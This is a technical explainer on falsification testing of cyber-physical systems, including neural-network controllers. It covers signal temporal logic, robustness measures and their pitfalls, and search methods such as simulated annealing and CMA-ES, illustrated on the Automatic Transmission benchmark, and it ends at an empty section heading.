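# Falsification and scenario testing of learned cyber-physical systems in simulation

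## What falsification is and what it needs

Falsification is a way of testing cyber-physical systems in simulation. In these systems, software senses and acts on a physical process. Examples include a driverless car, an aircraft's collision-avoidance system, an engine controller and a pacemaker. An engineer writes down a requirement, a condition that every run of the system should meet. A search program then simulates the system many times with different inputs, looking for a counterexample, which is an input that makes the system break the requirement.

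Engineers use falsification mainly when they cannot prove that no counterexample exists, which is usually the case when part of the system is a neural network.

### The closed loop

Control engineers call the physical part of such a system the plant. In a car, the plant is the vehicle, with its mass, tires and engine. Sensors measure the plant and its surroundings, and a controller turns the measurements into a command, such as a braking force. The command changes the state of the plant, which the sensors then measure. The loop is closed because the controller's output affects its next input. The environment consists of other traffic, weather and the road, and it acts on both the plant and the sensors.

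Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, write one turn of the loop as two equations:

$$u_k = N(x_{k-1}), \qquad x_k = P(x_{k-1}, u_k)$$

Here $x$ is the state of the plant, $u$ the command, $N$ the controller (a neural network in their case) and $P$ the plant. A simulator starts from an initial state $x_0$ and repeats these two steps. A trajectory is the record of all signals over one run. A small error by the network at one step changes the state it receives at the next, so errors can build up over a run. Testing the network on stored inputs would miss this buildup.

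A learned component can replace the controller in the loop. In one standard test problem, a neural network holds a magnet at a commanded height. Some learned controllers are trained to imitate an existing controller, and others are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that yield a high total numerical reward.

A neural network can also handle perception. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont et al., 2019) tested a simulated car that must steer around a broken-down vehicle and some traffic cones. Conventional vision software kept the car in its lane, while a neural network estimated the distance to the cones from camera images. When the estimate fell below 15 meters, the car began to change lanes. The effect of an error in that estimate depends on the rest of the loop. Overestimating the distance by a few meters may be harmless at low speed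 but cause a crash at high speed.

### Why proof is often out of reach

A proof of safety would cover every allowed input. To produce one, a verification tool needs a mathematical description of the whole loop that it can analyze. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) notes that tools can verify some properties of small networks by analyzing their weights, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for this. Engineers then treat the network as a black box, which they can run but not reason about.

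The yearly ARCH competition gives an idea of what verification tools can currently handle. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons. The tool CORA proved in about three seconds of computing that the car keeps a safe distance for the five seconds after the car ahead brakes. The proof covers only a narrow range of starting conditions, with the car's own speed between 30 and 30.2. For a spacecraft-docking controller with two layers of 256 neurons and a 40-second horizon, CORA reached no verdict. Simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's estimate of the states the spacecraft might reach grew too large to be useful.

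Another limit will remain however fast computers become. A hybrid automaton is the standard mathematical model of a system that combines discrete modes with continuous quantities, as a gearbox combines gears with speed. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998), in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every hybrid automaton, whether it ever reaches a given set of states. The problem is undecidable even for a finite-state machine with ordinary clocks and a single stopwatch, which is a clock that can pause. Schilling and Zimmermann proved the same for loops with a neural network as controller, even if the plant only adopts the network's output as its next state. They showed that a network with three inputs and three outputs can carry out one step of a two-counter machine, a very simple computer that can run any program. The loop repeats this step,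 so deciding whether it ever reaches a bad state would require deciding whether a program ever halts, which no algorithm can do in general.

These theorems concern whole classes of systems and runs of unlimited length. They do not rule out a proof about one controller over five seconds, such as CORA's cruise-control result.

Cameras bring a different difficulty in that the property to be proved is hard to state. *CAMUS* (2019), a proposal for specifying perception systems with the help of simulators, points out that no exact characterization exists of what a pedestrian looks like, let alone in all weathers and from all angles. This makes it hard to specify precisely that a detector finds every pedestrian in every image. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, suggest specifying the behavior of the whole car instead of the detector, for instance that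 it keeps a minimum distance from every object. This condition does not involve images, and it is easy to check in a simulator, which holds the true position of every object. Proving it is harder, because a proof would still need a mathematical account of how scenes turn into pixels.

### The falsification problem

Falsification requires much less than a proof. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) states the problem as follows. A simulator $M$ takes an initial state $x_0$ and an input signal $u$, and returns a trajectory $M(x_0, u)$. The task is to find an allowed $x_0$ and $u$ whose trajectory violates a given requirement $\varphi$. This statement doesn't refer to the simulator's internals, so the same search works on a lookup table, a page of differential equations or a large neural network.

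One complete effort of this kind is a campaign. It needs:

- An executable model of the machine and its surroundings. This may be a diagram in Simulink, a widely used program for modeling control systems, or a driving simulator connected to the car's actual control code.
- An input space, which fixes what the search may vary and within what ranges. In an F-16 test problem from the ARCH competition, only the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw vary. Where an input changes over time, tools usually build the signal from a finite list of values, the control points, and fill in the gaps between them.
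- A requirement precise enough for a program to check.
- A search method that picks the next input. Random choice is the simplest. Most methods instead use earlier runs, and in particular their robustness, a number for how close each run came to a violation.
- A budget, the number of simulations that the campaign may use. Two of the tools in the 2026 competition, ARIsTEO and ATheNA, had a limit of 1,500 per attempt.

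A successful campaign returns a counterexample, which anyone with the same model can check by rerunning it. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that relies on this: teams run their tools on their own machines and submit the inputs they found, and an organizer checks whether those inputs violate the requirements. If the budget runs out before the search finds a counterexample, the campaign returns no verdict, because the requirement may hold or the search may have missed an input that violates it.

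### Writing requirements in signal temporal logic

A program cannot check a requirement as vague as "the car should settle down quickly after a disturbance", so most work on falsification uses a formal language, most commonly signal temporal logic (STL). Maler and Nickovic (2004) introduced STL in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* for stating the desired properties of signals that vary continuously.

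An STL formula is built from comparisons such as $speed \le 120$, combined with "not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$), "implies" ($\rightarrow$) and operators that refer to time. The basic time operator is "until". The formula $p\ \mathbf{U}_{[a,\,b]}\ q$ holds at time $t$ if $q$ is true at some moment between $t+a$ and $t+b$, and $p$ holds from $t$ up to that moment. The other two time operators can be defined from "until". "Eventually", $\mathbf{F}_{[a,\,b]}\,q$, means that $q$ is true at some moment in the interval, which is "until" with nothing required in the meantime. "Always", $\mathbf{G}_{[a,\,b]}\,q$, means that $q$ is true throughout the interval, which is equivalent to $\neg\mathbf{F}_{[a,\,b]}\,\neg q$. Some authors write $\Diamond$ and $\Box$ instead of $\mathbf{F}$ and $\mathbf{G}$.

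Here is one requirement for each operator. The first two come from the survey by Corso and colleagues, and the third is adapted from part of a longer requirement for a gearbox.

- Two aircraft are never within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time: $\mathbf{G}_{[0,\,\infty)}\,\neg(d_h < 500 \wedge d_v < 100)$.
- The vehicle comes within 10 feet of its goal at some point in the next 100 seconds: $\mathbf{F}_{[0,\,100]}\,(d_{goal} < 10)$.
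- The car stays in fourth gear until it reaches 120 miles per hour, which it does within one second: $(gear = 4)\ \mathbf{U}_{[0,\,1]}\ (speed \ge 120)$.

A requirement's time bounds determine what a simulation can show about it. A 100-second run is long enough to show whether the second requirement is met. The first has no end time, so a finite run can violate it but never confirm it. If the second had no deadline, a finite run could confirm it but never violate it, because the vehicle might still arrive later.

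Operators can also be nested. *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, by Maler and Ničković, gives a requirement that includes $\mathbf{F}_{[0,\,600]}\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,\,300]}\,(|x| < 1)$. This means that within 600 time units, the magnitude of the signal $x$ must fall below 1 and then stay there for at least 300 units. The order matters because if F and G were swapped, each keeping its own interval, a single brief dip at time 400 would satisfy the formula.

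### The running example: an automatic transmission

Much of the research on falsification uses the same small model, Automatic Transmission, which simulates a car with an automatic gearbox. *Benchmarks for Temporal Logic Requirements for Automotive Systems* (Hoxha, Abbas and Fainekos, 2015) proposed it as a standard test problem. It is a slightly modified version of a demonstration model by MathWorks, the maker of Simulink. Its inputs are the throttle, which ranges from 0 to 100, and the brake, which ranges from 0 to 325 in the competition's version. Its outputs are the car's speed in miles per hour, the engine speed in revolutions per minute, and the gear, from first to fourth. The car always starts at rest and the model contains no randomness, so the same inputs always give the same trajectory.

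The model is small, with 69 Simulink blocks, but it is hard to verify. Its equations are nonlinear and partly given as lookup tables, and the timing of gear changes depends on the speed, the inputs and how long a condition has lasted. In 2015, Hoxha and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could verify their requirements for it. The model contains no neural network, but it can stand in for systems that contain one because the search uses only the inputs and the resulting trajectory.

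The simplest of its requirements, AT1, is that the speed stays at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds:

$$\varphi_{AT1} = \mathbf{G}_{[0,\,20]}\,(speed \le 120)$$

The competition's list has "less than 120", which makes a difference only for a run that peaks at exactly 120. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues build the inputs from seven control points for the throttle and three for the brake, spread evenly over 50 seconds, so each candidate is a list of ten numbers. Full throttle at all seven points with no braking takes the car to 120.2 at the 20-second mark, so this model narrowly violates AT1. A driver would probably try that input first, but a numerical search method has only ten unlabeled numbers to work with, and the practical question is how many simulations it needs to find that input.

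### Any failure, the likeliest failure, the chance of failure

For AT1, holding the pedal down for 20 seconds counts because the input space allows it, whether or not anyone would really do it. This rule is less satisfactory for a car in traffic. The thesis *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation* points out that it is almost always possible to force a failure in large and complex environments. If a simulated pedestrian can move in any way at all, he can get run over even by an excellent driver, and such a failure tells the designers very little.

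Corso and colleagues accordingly separate three tasks. Let $w$ be a sequence of disturbances, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements, and let $f(w)$ be the trajectory that results. Falsification looks for any $w$ such that $f(w)$ violates $\varphi$. The other two tasks need a disturbance model $p(w)$ as well, which gives the probability of each sequence and which engineers build from expert knowledge or from data. The search for the most likely failure is

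$$\arg\max_w\ p(w) \quad \text{such that } f(w) \text{ violates } \varphi,$$

and the failure probability is the chance that a sequence drawn at random from the model leads to a violation:

$$P_{fail} = \Pr_{w \sim p}\,[\,f(w) \text{ violates } \varphi\,].$$

Designers can use the most likely failure to decide what to repair first, while certification decisions require the failure probability. Neither can be derived from the other, since many unlikely failures can add up to a considerable risk. Both also depend on the disturbance model $p$, so a poor model makes both unreliable. A counterexample from plain falsification, however, violates the requirement whatever probabilities one assigns.

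### A short history

The Automatic Transmission model is older than most of the methods now tested on it. Zhao, Krogh and Hubbard used it in 2003 to generate test inputs with a genetic algorithm, which produces new candidates from the best earlier ones. STL followed in 2004. In 2009 Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas published a robustness measure for temporal logic, which gave search methods a number to minimize instead of a pass or fail. Two Matlab toolboxes, Breach (2010) and S-TaLiRo (2011), made this kind of search widely available. In 2015 Ritchie Lee and colleagues presented adaptive stress testing, which looks for the most likely failure, in work on an airborne collision-avoidance system. By 2019 Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes and scenarios, was supplying the test scenes for VerifAI, the toolkit that Dreossi and colleagues used on the car with the traffic cones.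 The ARCH competition has published comparisons of falsification tools since 2017. The 2026 competition included eight tools, one of which, CRLFal, was new and searches by reinforcement learning. In the same year Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a large language model to choose inputs.

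## Measuring how close a trajectory comes to a violation

A pass-or-fail verdict gives a search program little information for choosing its next input. A car that peaks at 60 miles per hour and one that peaks at 119.6 both pass AT1, but only the faster one is close to a violation. Robustness differs between the two runs, so the program can base its next input on the faster one.

Fainekos and Pappas (2009) defined the measure for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*. In their opening example, two signals both meet the condition that a drop below −10 is followed within 2 time units by a rise above 10, but one only just meets it and fails with a little noise. Donzé and Maler (2010) restated the measure for STL in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*.

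### The rules

Write $\rho(\varphi, x, t)$ for the robustness of formula $\varphi$ on trajectory $x$ at time $t$. The value for a whole run is the one at $t = 0$. The smallest formulas, called atoms, are comparisons of the form $h(x(t)) \ge 0$. For $speed \le 120$, for instance, $h$ is $120 - speed$. Each larger formula gets its value from its parts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\rho(h \ge 0,\, x,\, t) &= h(x(t)) \\
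\rho(\neg\varphi,\, x,\, t) &= -\rho(\varphi, x, t) \\
\rho(\varphi \wedge \psi,\, x,\, t) &= \min\big(\rho(\varphi, x, t),\ \rho(\psi, x, t)\big) \\
\rho(\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\, x,\, t) &= \inf_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, x, t') \\
\rho(\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\, x,\, t) &= \sup_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, x, t') \\
\rho(\varphi\, \mathbf{U}_{[a,b]}\, \psi,\, x,\, t) &= \sup_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \min\Big(\rho(\psi, x, t'),\ \inf_{t'' \in [t,\,t']} \rho(\varphi, x, t'')\Big)
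\end{aligned}
$$

The infimum (inf) and supremum (sup) are in practice the lowest and highest values over the interval. "And" takes the minimum of its parts because it fails if any part fails, and "always" takes the minimum over time for the same reason. "Or" takes the maximum. Since $\varphi \rightarrow \psi$ means "not $\varphi$, or $\psi$", the value of an implication is $\max(-\rho(\varphi), \rho(\psi))$.

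The rule for "until" scores every moment at which $\psi$ might come true. A moment's score is the smaller of $\psi$'s margin at that moment and $\varphi$'s lowest margin up to then. Suppose that at second 3 $\psi$ holds by 2 and $\varphi$'s margin has never dropped below 5. That moment scores 2. If at second 4 $\psi$ holds by 3 but $\varphi$'s margin has dropped to 1, that moment scores 1. The formula's score is the highest of these scores over all moments, so it is at least 2 here.

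For AT1 the rules reduce to one subtraction:

$$\rho(\varphi_{AT1}, x, 0) = \inf_{t \in [0,20]} (120 - speed(t)) = 120 - \sup_{t \in [0,20]} speed(t)$$

The full-throttle run peaks at 120.2, so its robustness is about −0.2. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compare it with a near miss, in which the car has full throttle at the first three control points and none afterwards. In that run the car peaks at about 119.6 within the window, so the robustness is about +0.4.

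### What the sign and the size guarantee

Fainekos and Pappas proved that a trajectory with positive robustness meets the requirement and one with negative robustness violates it. A trajectory with robustness 0 may do either. For example, a car whose speed peaks at exactly 120 has robustness 0 under both versions of AT1, but it meets "at most 120" and violates "less than 120".

If a trajectory has robustness $r$, every trajectory closer to it than $|r|$ gets the same verdict, where the distance between two trajectories is the largest gap between them at any one moment. For example, any speed trace that stays within 0.4 miles per hour of the near miss also meets AT1.

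This value measures the distance between outputs, not between inputs. The passing and failing inputs above differ by the full range of the pedal at four of the seven throttle points, yet their peak speeds differ by only 0.6. A small positive value also doesn't mean that a violation is possible, because the tube may contain trajectories that no allowed input produces.

The tube also helps when a requirement applies at every instant but the simulator records only samples, taken every hundredth of a second in Khandait and colleagues' competition. Fainekos and Pappas gave conditions under which a verdict on the samples also holds for the continuous signal. Roughly, the signal must not be able to move farther between consecutive samples than the margin computed from the samples, and the samples must be close enough together for the requirement's time bounds.

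The true distance to a violation can be larger than the computed value. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that stays at 0 and a requirement that it always lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the two ranges allow everything between −2 and 2, so the signal is 2 away from a violation, but the rules return 1. For the same signal, the rules return 0 for the requirement "always $x \ge 0$ or $x \le 0$", which no signal can violate. For a satisfied requirement, the value is exact if the formula contains only atoms, "and" and "always", as AT1 does.

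The wording of a requirement therefore affects its score. "If $a$ then $b$, otherwise $c$" can be written as $(a \wedge b) \vee (\neg a \wedge c)$ or as $(a \rightarrow b) \wedge (\neg a \rightarrow c)$, which are logically equivalent. But on a run where $a$, $b$ and $c$ have robustness 1, 3 and 4, the first formula scores 1 and the second scores 3.

The measure, which Akazaki and Hasuo (2015) call a "vertical margin" in *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, also does not account for timing. Donzé and Maler compare three signals that must become positive before a deadline. One is positive most of the time, one has a short spike, and one rises just before the deadline. All three have the same peak and therefore the same robustness, although a slight delay would make the late one fail. Donzé and Maler define a separate measure, time robustness,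 for how far events can shift earlier or later without changing the verdict.

### Critical time

Because the rules consist of minima and maxima, the final value usually comes from one signal at one instant. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues call this instant the critical time. For AT1, it is when speed peaks within the window, which is at 20 seconds in both of their runs.

With nested operators it takes more care to find. Their example is

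$$\varphi = \mathbf{G}_{[0,10]}\,\mathbf{F}_{[1,3]}\,(x \ge 0)$$

For every time $t$ in the first 10 seconds, $x$ must be at least 0 at some point between $t+1$ and $t+3$. The inner operator finds the highest value of $x$ in this two-second window for each $t$, and the outer operator picks the $t$ with the lowest peak. For the signal in their example, this is $t = 2$, whose window runs from 3 to 5. In that window, $x$ is highest at the start, where $x(3) = 0.6$, so the robustness is 0.6 and the critical time is 3.

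The critical time is 3, even though the outer operator selects $t = 2$. The window for $t = 2$ doesn't contain the signal's value at time 2, and every window that does contain it also contains time 3, so lowering $x(2)$ wouldn't change the robustness. When Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues lowered the signal slightly at time 3, the robustness fell to 0.54. An engineer can use the critical time to decide which part of a long trajectory to examine, and a search method can try to change the signal there.

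### How the measure misleads a search

A value that depends on one instant doesn't reflect the rest of the run. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (Lidén Eddeland, Claessen and colleagues, 2020) describes a condition that holds by a margin of 3 for most of a minute and dips to 1 at 48 seconds. Suppose a new input adds another near-failure at 20 seconds. The new run is closer to a violation overall, but its minimum margin is still 1, so the search program doesn't count the change as an improvement.

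Such plateaus can cover all the passing runs. In Lidén Eddeland and colleagues' version of the rules, an equation such as $gear = 4$ has the same margin whenever it is false. Under the requirement "never in fourth gear", every run that stays out of fourth gear therefore gets the same score, whether the car was about to shift up or standing still.

The value can also jump, and it can rise as the inputs approach a failure. The same researchers show this with a small model that has two inputs between 0 and 1 and fails only when both are at least 0.9. Elsewhere its robustness is $2((u_1+1)^2 + (u_2+1)^2)$, which is 4 when both inputs are 0 and rises to about 14 next to the failing corner. Inside the corner it drops to −8.6 or lower. A program that keeps stepping toward lower robustness therefore moves away from the only failures.

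#### Signals of different scale

Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, study what researchers call the scale problem with this requirement:

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,30]}\,\big((rpm > 4000) \rightarrow (speed > 20)\big)$$

At each instant its value is $\max(4000 - rpm,\ speed - 20)$, so a violation requires the engine to exceed 4,000 revolutions per minute while the car's speed is below 20. If the engine turns at 3,000 revolutions per minute and the car is doing 60, the value is $\max(1000, 40) = 1000$. Slowing the car to 25 brings it closer to a violation, but the value is $\max(1000, 5)$, which is still 1000. The car's speed has no effect until the engine is within a few dozen revolutions per minute of its limit. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour makes this worse, because the same margin becomes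 60,000.

The margin of an "and" requirement is the minimum of its parts' margins, so the signal with the small numbers hides the other. For example, if a requirement combines $gear < 6$ with $speed < 130$, a four-speed gearbox always has a gear margin between 2 and 5. The speed margin then affects the result only in the last few miles per hour below 130, even though the gear condition can never fail.

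#### Implications with a false premise

Zhang and colleagues report that most requirements in industry take the form "always, if this trigger occurs, that countermeasure follows". Such a requirement holds whenever the trigger is absent, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. The competition's requirement AT6a is an example from the gearbox model, with $\omega$ for the engine speed:

$$(\mathbf{G}_{[0,30]}\ \omega < 3000) \rightarrow (\mathbf{G}_{[0,4]}\ speed < 35)$$

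To violate AT6a, the car must reach a speed of 35 within four seconds while the engine speed stays below 3,000 for all thirty seconds. If the driver floors the pedal and revs the engine to 4,500, the run satisfies AT6a however fast the car goes, with a robustness of at least 1,500. This large margin contains no information about the car's speed, so a campaign of only such runs would never test the speed limit.

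### Repairs

Lidén Eddeland and colleagues replaced minimum and maximum with operations that respond to every part. In their additive semantics, a formula has a truth value and a separate, non-negative margin. If two conditions with margins $x$ and $y$ both hold, their conjunction gets

$$\frac{1}{\frac{1}{x} + \frac{1}{y}}$$

which is the formula for two electrical resistors in parallel. Margins of 10 and 10 give 5, and margins of 10 and 2 give about 1.7. A drop in either one lowers the result, and the smaller one has more weight. If both conditions fail, their margins add up. "Always" combines all the instants of a run in the same way, so a second near-failure now lowers the score. For implications, they multiply the premise's margin by a constant, which encourages the search to make the premise true before it attacks the conclusion.

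Under the additive rules, a run that almost fails at one moment can score as safer than a less dangerous run if its margin is very large the rest of the time. Scale also remains a problem. Two true conditions joined by "or" get the sum of their margins, so in the example with the engine and the slowing car the value would fall, but only from 1,040 to 1,005. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier scheme that adds and multiplies margins.

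Other repairs average or smooth the values. Akazaki and Hasuo added averaged versions of "until" and "eventually" to STL, which draw on the whole time interval instead of its best moment. Smooth semantics replace the minimum with a function that has a gradient everywhere, such as

$$-\frac{1}{k} \ln \sum_i e^{-k r_i}$$

where the $r_i$ are the margins and a larger $k$ brings the result closer to the true minimum. As Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues note, smooth measures suit gradient-based optimization and the design of controllers. Smoothing can cost the guarantee about the sign. With $k = 1$ and two margins of 0.3, this function returns about −0.39 although both conditions hold, so a tool would have to confirm any supposed counterexample with the exact rules. The idea of a single critical time no longer fits either, because many instants now contribute to the value.

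#### ForeSee

Zhang and colleagues do not combine margins. Their program works on one half of an "and" or "or" at a time and treats the choice of half as a multi-armed bandit problem, trying both and returning to the one where it makes more progress. It measures progress by how much it has lowered that half's robustness relative to the half's own earlier values, so units cancel out. In their experiments, changing the units made almost no difference to the results.

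The tool ForeSee, from the same group, extends this to formulas with many parts. Its measure, QB-robustness, computes a numerical margin along one chosen path through the formula and treats everything off the path as true or false. In the example with the engine and the car, ForeSee could choose the engine speed. The value is then the lowest $4000 - rpm$ over the moments when the car is doing 20 mph or less. This avoids comparing miles per hour with revolutions per minute, and the sign is correct whichever path ForeSee takes. The choice of path affects how useful the number is, so ForeSee learns which path to use during the campaign by Monte Carlo tree search, which gives more simulations to the branches that have given better results.

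### What the comparisons found

Lidén Eddeland and colleagues compared the additive rules with minimum and maximum. They also included a constant score of +100 for a pass and −100 for a violation, which gives the search no guidance, so it amounts to random testing. Each combination had 20 attempts of up to 1,000 simulations. The table shows, for six of their tests, how many attempts found a counterexample.

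| Requirement | Min/max | Additive | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gearbox: engine speed below 3,500 when in fourth gear with throttle between 45 and 50 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Gearbox: no fourth gear in the first 4.5 seconds | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Fuel control: air-fuel ratio within 17% of its target | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Signal converter: three internal states between −1 and 1, input within ±0.35 | 12 | 20 | 20 |
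| Signal converter: same requirement, input within ±0.45 | 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Two-input model that fails only in one corner | 3 | 3 | 20 |

No measure won overall. On the signal converter, slightly widening the input range reversed the ranking for the same requirement. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues suspect that one of the converter's three states is far easier to push out of bounds than the other two, so adding information about those two dilutes the useful information. Their gearbox result for fourth gear, where all three scores did about as well as chance, fits the plateau described above. They criticize earlier work for leaving out a random baseline, and the table supports this criticism, because without the last column the additive rules would look like a clear improvement for the converter at ±0.35. In *Falsification of Signal-Based Specifications for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lidén Eddeland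 (2019) likewise concludes that it is hard to provide a method that always works best, and that the challenge is to identify which properties of the system matter.

The evidence for ForeSee is more one-sided, but its developers ran the experiments and selected requirements that each involve at least two signals. They ran ForeSee and Breach 30 times on each of 30 requirements. ForeSee succeeded more often on 25, and by a wide margin on 15. Breach did better on four, but only one of those differences was clear. That requirement fails only if all of its parts fail together, and each part is hard to violate, so no path was better than another and ForeSee wasted time comparing them.

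The developers also multiplied individual signals by powers of ten. On some requirements, Breach went from nearly always succeeding to never succeeding, while ForeSee's success rate hardly changed. One of these tests is evidence against fixing the problem by bringing all signals to the same size. For a requirement that limits speed to 135 and engine speed to 4,780, Breach did worst when speed was multiplied by 100, which puts both signals in the thousands, and best when speed was scaled down.

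### Requirements that miss their author's meaning

All of these measures require a formula, and writing one is difficult. At Volvo, Lidén Eddeland and colleagues let test engineers draw requirements in Simulink, which the engineers already knew, and automatically translated the diagrams into STL. They converted 94 requirements for an electric motor and a battery, and Volvo then ran falsification on both models continuously during development. The motor formulas contained 61 operators on average and as many as 336, and few people could check one that long by reading it.

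A short formula can also fail to express what the engineer meant. The near miss under AT1 passes with a robustness of +0.4, but the car exceeds 120 shortly after the 20-second window closes. If the engineer meant that the car should never exceed 120, this run is a failure. Additive robustness and QB-robustness would still be positive, because the run meets the requirement as written.

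## Searching by numerical optimization: S-TaLiRo and Breach

Robustness turns falsification into a minimization problem. Most tools, including the toolboxes S-TaLiRo and Breach, pass this problem to an optimizer, a general-purpose program that looks for the lowest value of a function. The optimizer's only information is the lists of control-point values it has tried and the robustness of each, and every new list requires one simulation.

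### One campaign, step by step

For AT1, which limits the speed to 120 for the first 20 seconds, a campaign runs as follows:

1. The engineer chooses the control points, here the same seven for the throttle and three for the brake as before. The throttle points are about 8.3 seconds apart and the brake points 25 seconds.
2. The optimizer picks a first list of ten values, often at random.
3. The tool interpolates between the control points. It can hold each value until the next point, draw straight lines or fit a smooth curve.
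4. The simulator runs the car with these two signals and returns the trajectory.
5. A monitor, the part of the tool that evaluates the requirement, computes the robustness.
6. If the value is negative, the tool reports the input and stops. Otherwise the optimizer proposes another list and the tool goes back to step 3, until the budget runs out.

With straight lines between the points, only the first four throttle values and the first two brake values affect the car before second 20. The other four values don't affect AT1, but the optimizer lacks this information, so it wastes simulations varying them.

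### What the control points exclude

The choice in step 1 also limits which signals the campaign can test. Straight lines between points 8.3 seconds apart cannot produce a two-second tap on the throttle. If only such a tap breaks a requirement, no optimizer will find the failure, however many simulations it runs.

Ten numbers can also describe a different set of signals. *Finding Unknown Unknowns using Cyber-Physical System Simulators (Extended Report)* (2025) uses five pairs of throttle and brake values for the same gearbox model and holds each pair for six seconds. Unlike straight lines, these signals can jump, but both pedals can change only at the same fixed moments.

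*Stochastic Local Search for Falsification of Hybrid Systems* (Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues) shows how much the number of control points can matter. The paper's test model fails if a signal falls at a certain rate between seconds 5 and 7. S-TaLiRo found no failure in 2,000 simulations with two or four control points, but with eight it found one after 17 simulations.

The number of possible signals grows exponentially with the number of points. If each point can take ten values, every additional point multiplies the number of candidates by ten. Deshmukh and colleagues' own tool, SITAR, therefore starts with a few points and adds more during the search. Starting from two unevenly spaced points, it found a violation of the same requirement in 206 simulations. That is many more than 17, but the engineer didn't have to guess the right number of points first.

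### Simulated annealing

The simplest way to use robustness is hill-climbing, which changes the input slightly and keeps the change if robustness falls. *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) notes that hill-climbing easily finds an input that breaks a speed limit of 120 over 30 seconds, since full throttle without braking is enough.

The same paper includes a requirement designed to defeat hill-climbing. The speed must either stay below 100 for the first 29 seconds or stay above 65 from second 29 to second 30. To violate it, the car has to reach 100 and then slow to 65 by second 30. If a run levels off at speed $v$, its robustness is the larger of $100 - v$ and $v - 65$, which is lowest at 82.5. Driving a little faster or slower throughout raises this value, so the search can stall at this local minimum unless it adds throttle early and brakes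 late in the same step.

Simulated annealing can leave a local minimum because it sometimes accepts a worse input. If the robustness changes by $\Delta$ from the current input to the proposed one, the method accepts the proposal with probability

$$P(\text{accept}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Delta \le 0 \\ e^{-\Delta/T} & \text{if } \Delta > 0 \end{cases}$$

where $T$ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the current AT1 run peaks at 110 and the proposed one at 108. The robustness rises from 10 to 12, so $\Delta = 2$. At $T = 5$ the method accepts this step with probability $e^{-0.4}$, or about 67%. At $T = 0.5$ the probability is $e^{-4}$, or about 2%. The temperature usually falls during a campaign, so the search roams widely at first and later settles.

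The right temperature depends on the requirement's units. For a limit on engine speed, a step might worsen the value by 200 revolutions per minute. At $T = 5$ the method would practically never accept such a step, so the search would behave like hill-climbing. On a plateau $\Delta$ is always 0, so the method accepts every proposal and moves at random.

Deshmukh and colleagues tested a model of this difficult kind. It fails only in one operating mode, which requires each of eight inputs to lie in a particular tenth of its range. A random choice of inputs has a one in 100 million chance of meeting all eight conditions. S-TaLiRo's simulated annealing had not found the failure after 3,000 simulations. SITAR, which picks values from a grid and keeps a list of inputs it has already tried, needed 2,058 simulations with an evenly spaced grid, but only 233 when the grid for those eight inputs contained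 just 0, 10, 90 and 100. The researchers anticipate the objection that such a grid gives the search extra information, and reply that design engineers can easily supply it.

### Nelder-Mead and CMA-ES

The Nelder-Mead method keeps one more candidate than there are numbers to choose, so eleven for AT1. In each round it tries to replace the worst candidate with its mirror image on the far side of the others. With only two throttle values to choose, the three candidates might be (40, 40), (60, 40) and (40, 60). If (40, 40) is the worst, the method reflects it through (50, 50), the midpoint of the other two, and tries (60, 60). If (60, 60) is the best so far, the method also tries (70, 70), which is further in the same direction. If (60, 60) is poor, the method tries a point closer to the midpoint, and if that fails too, it pulls all the candidates toward the best one.

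Most rounds take only one or two simulations, and the method doesn't need a gradient. But it is local, so the candidates tend to contract around a nearby local minimum. On a plateau, they contract without having found a direction to follow.

CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, works with a whole cloud of candidates. It draws each batch from a normal distribution,

$$x_i \sim \mathcal{N}(m,\ s^2 C)$$

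where $m$ is the center of the cloud, $s$ its size and the matrix $C$ its shape. After simulating the batch, it ranks the candidates by robustness, moves the center toward the better ones and stretches the cloud in the directions where they lay. If the car goes faster only when two neighboring throttle values rise together, the cloud lengthens along that diagonal. The cross-entropy method, another option in S-TaLiRo, also fits a distribution to the best samples.

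At the usual settings, each step of CMA-ES runs about ten simulations when the search is over ten numbers. The cloud of candidates can still shrink around a local minimum, and if all candidates score the same, their ranking contains no information. Khandait and colleagues report that ForeSee, which works on one part of a formula at a time, offers only CMA-ES because its developers found that CMA-ES outperformed other optimizers.

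### Bayesian optimization

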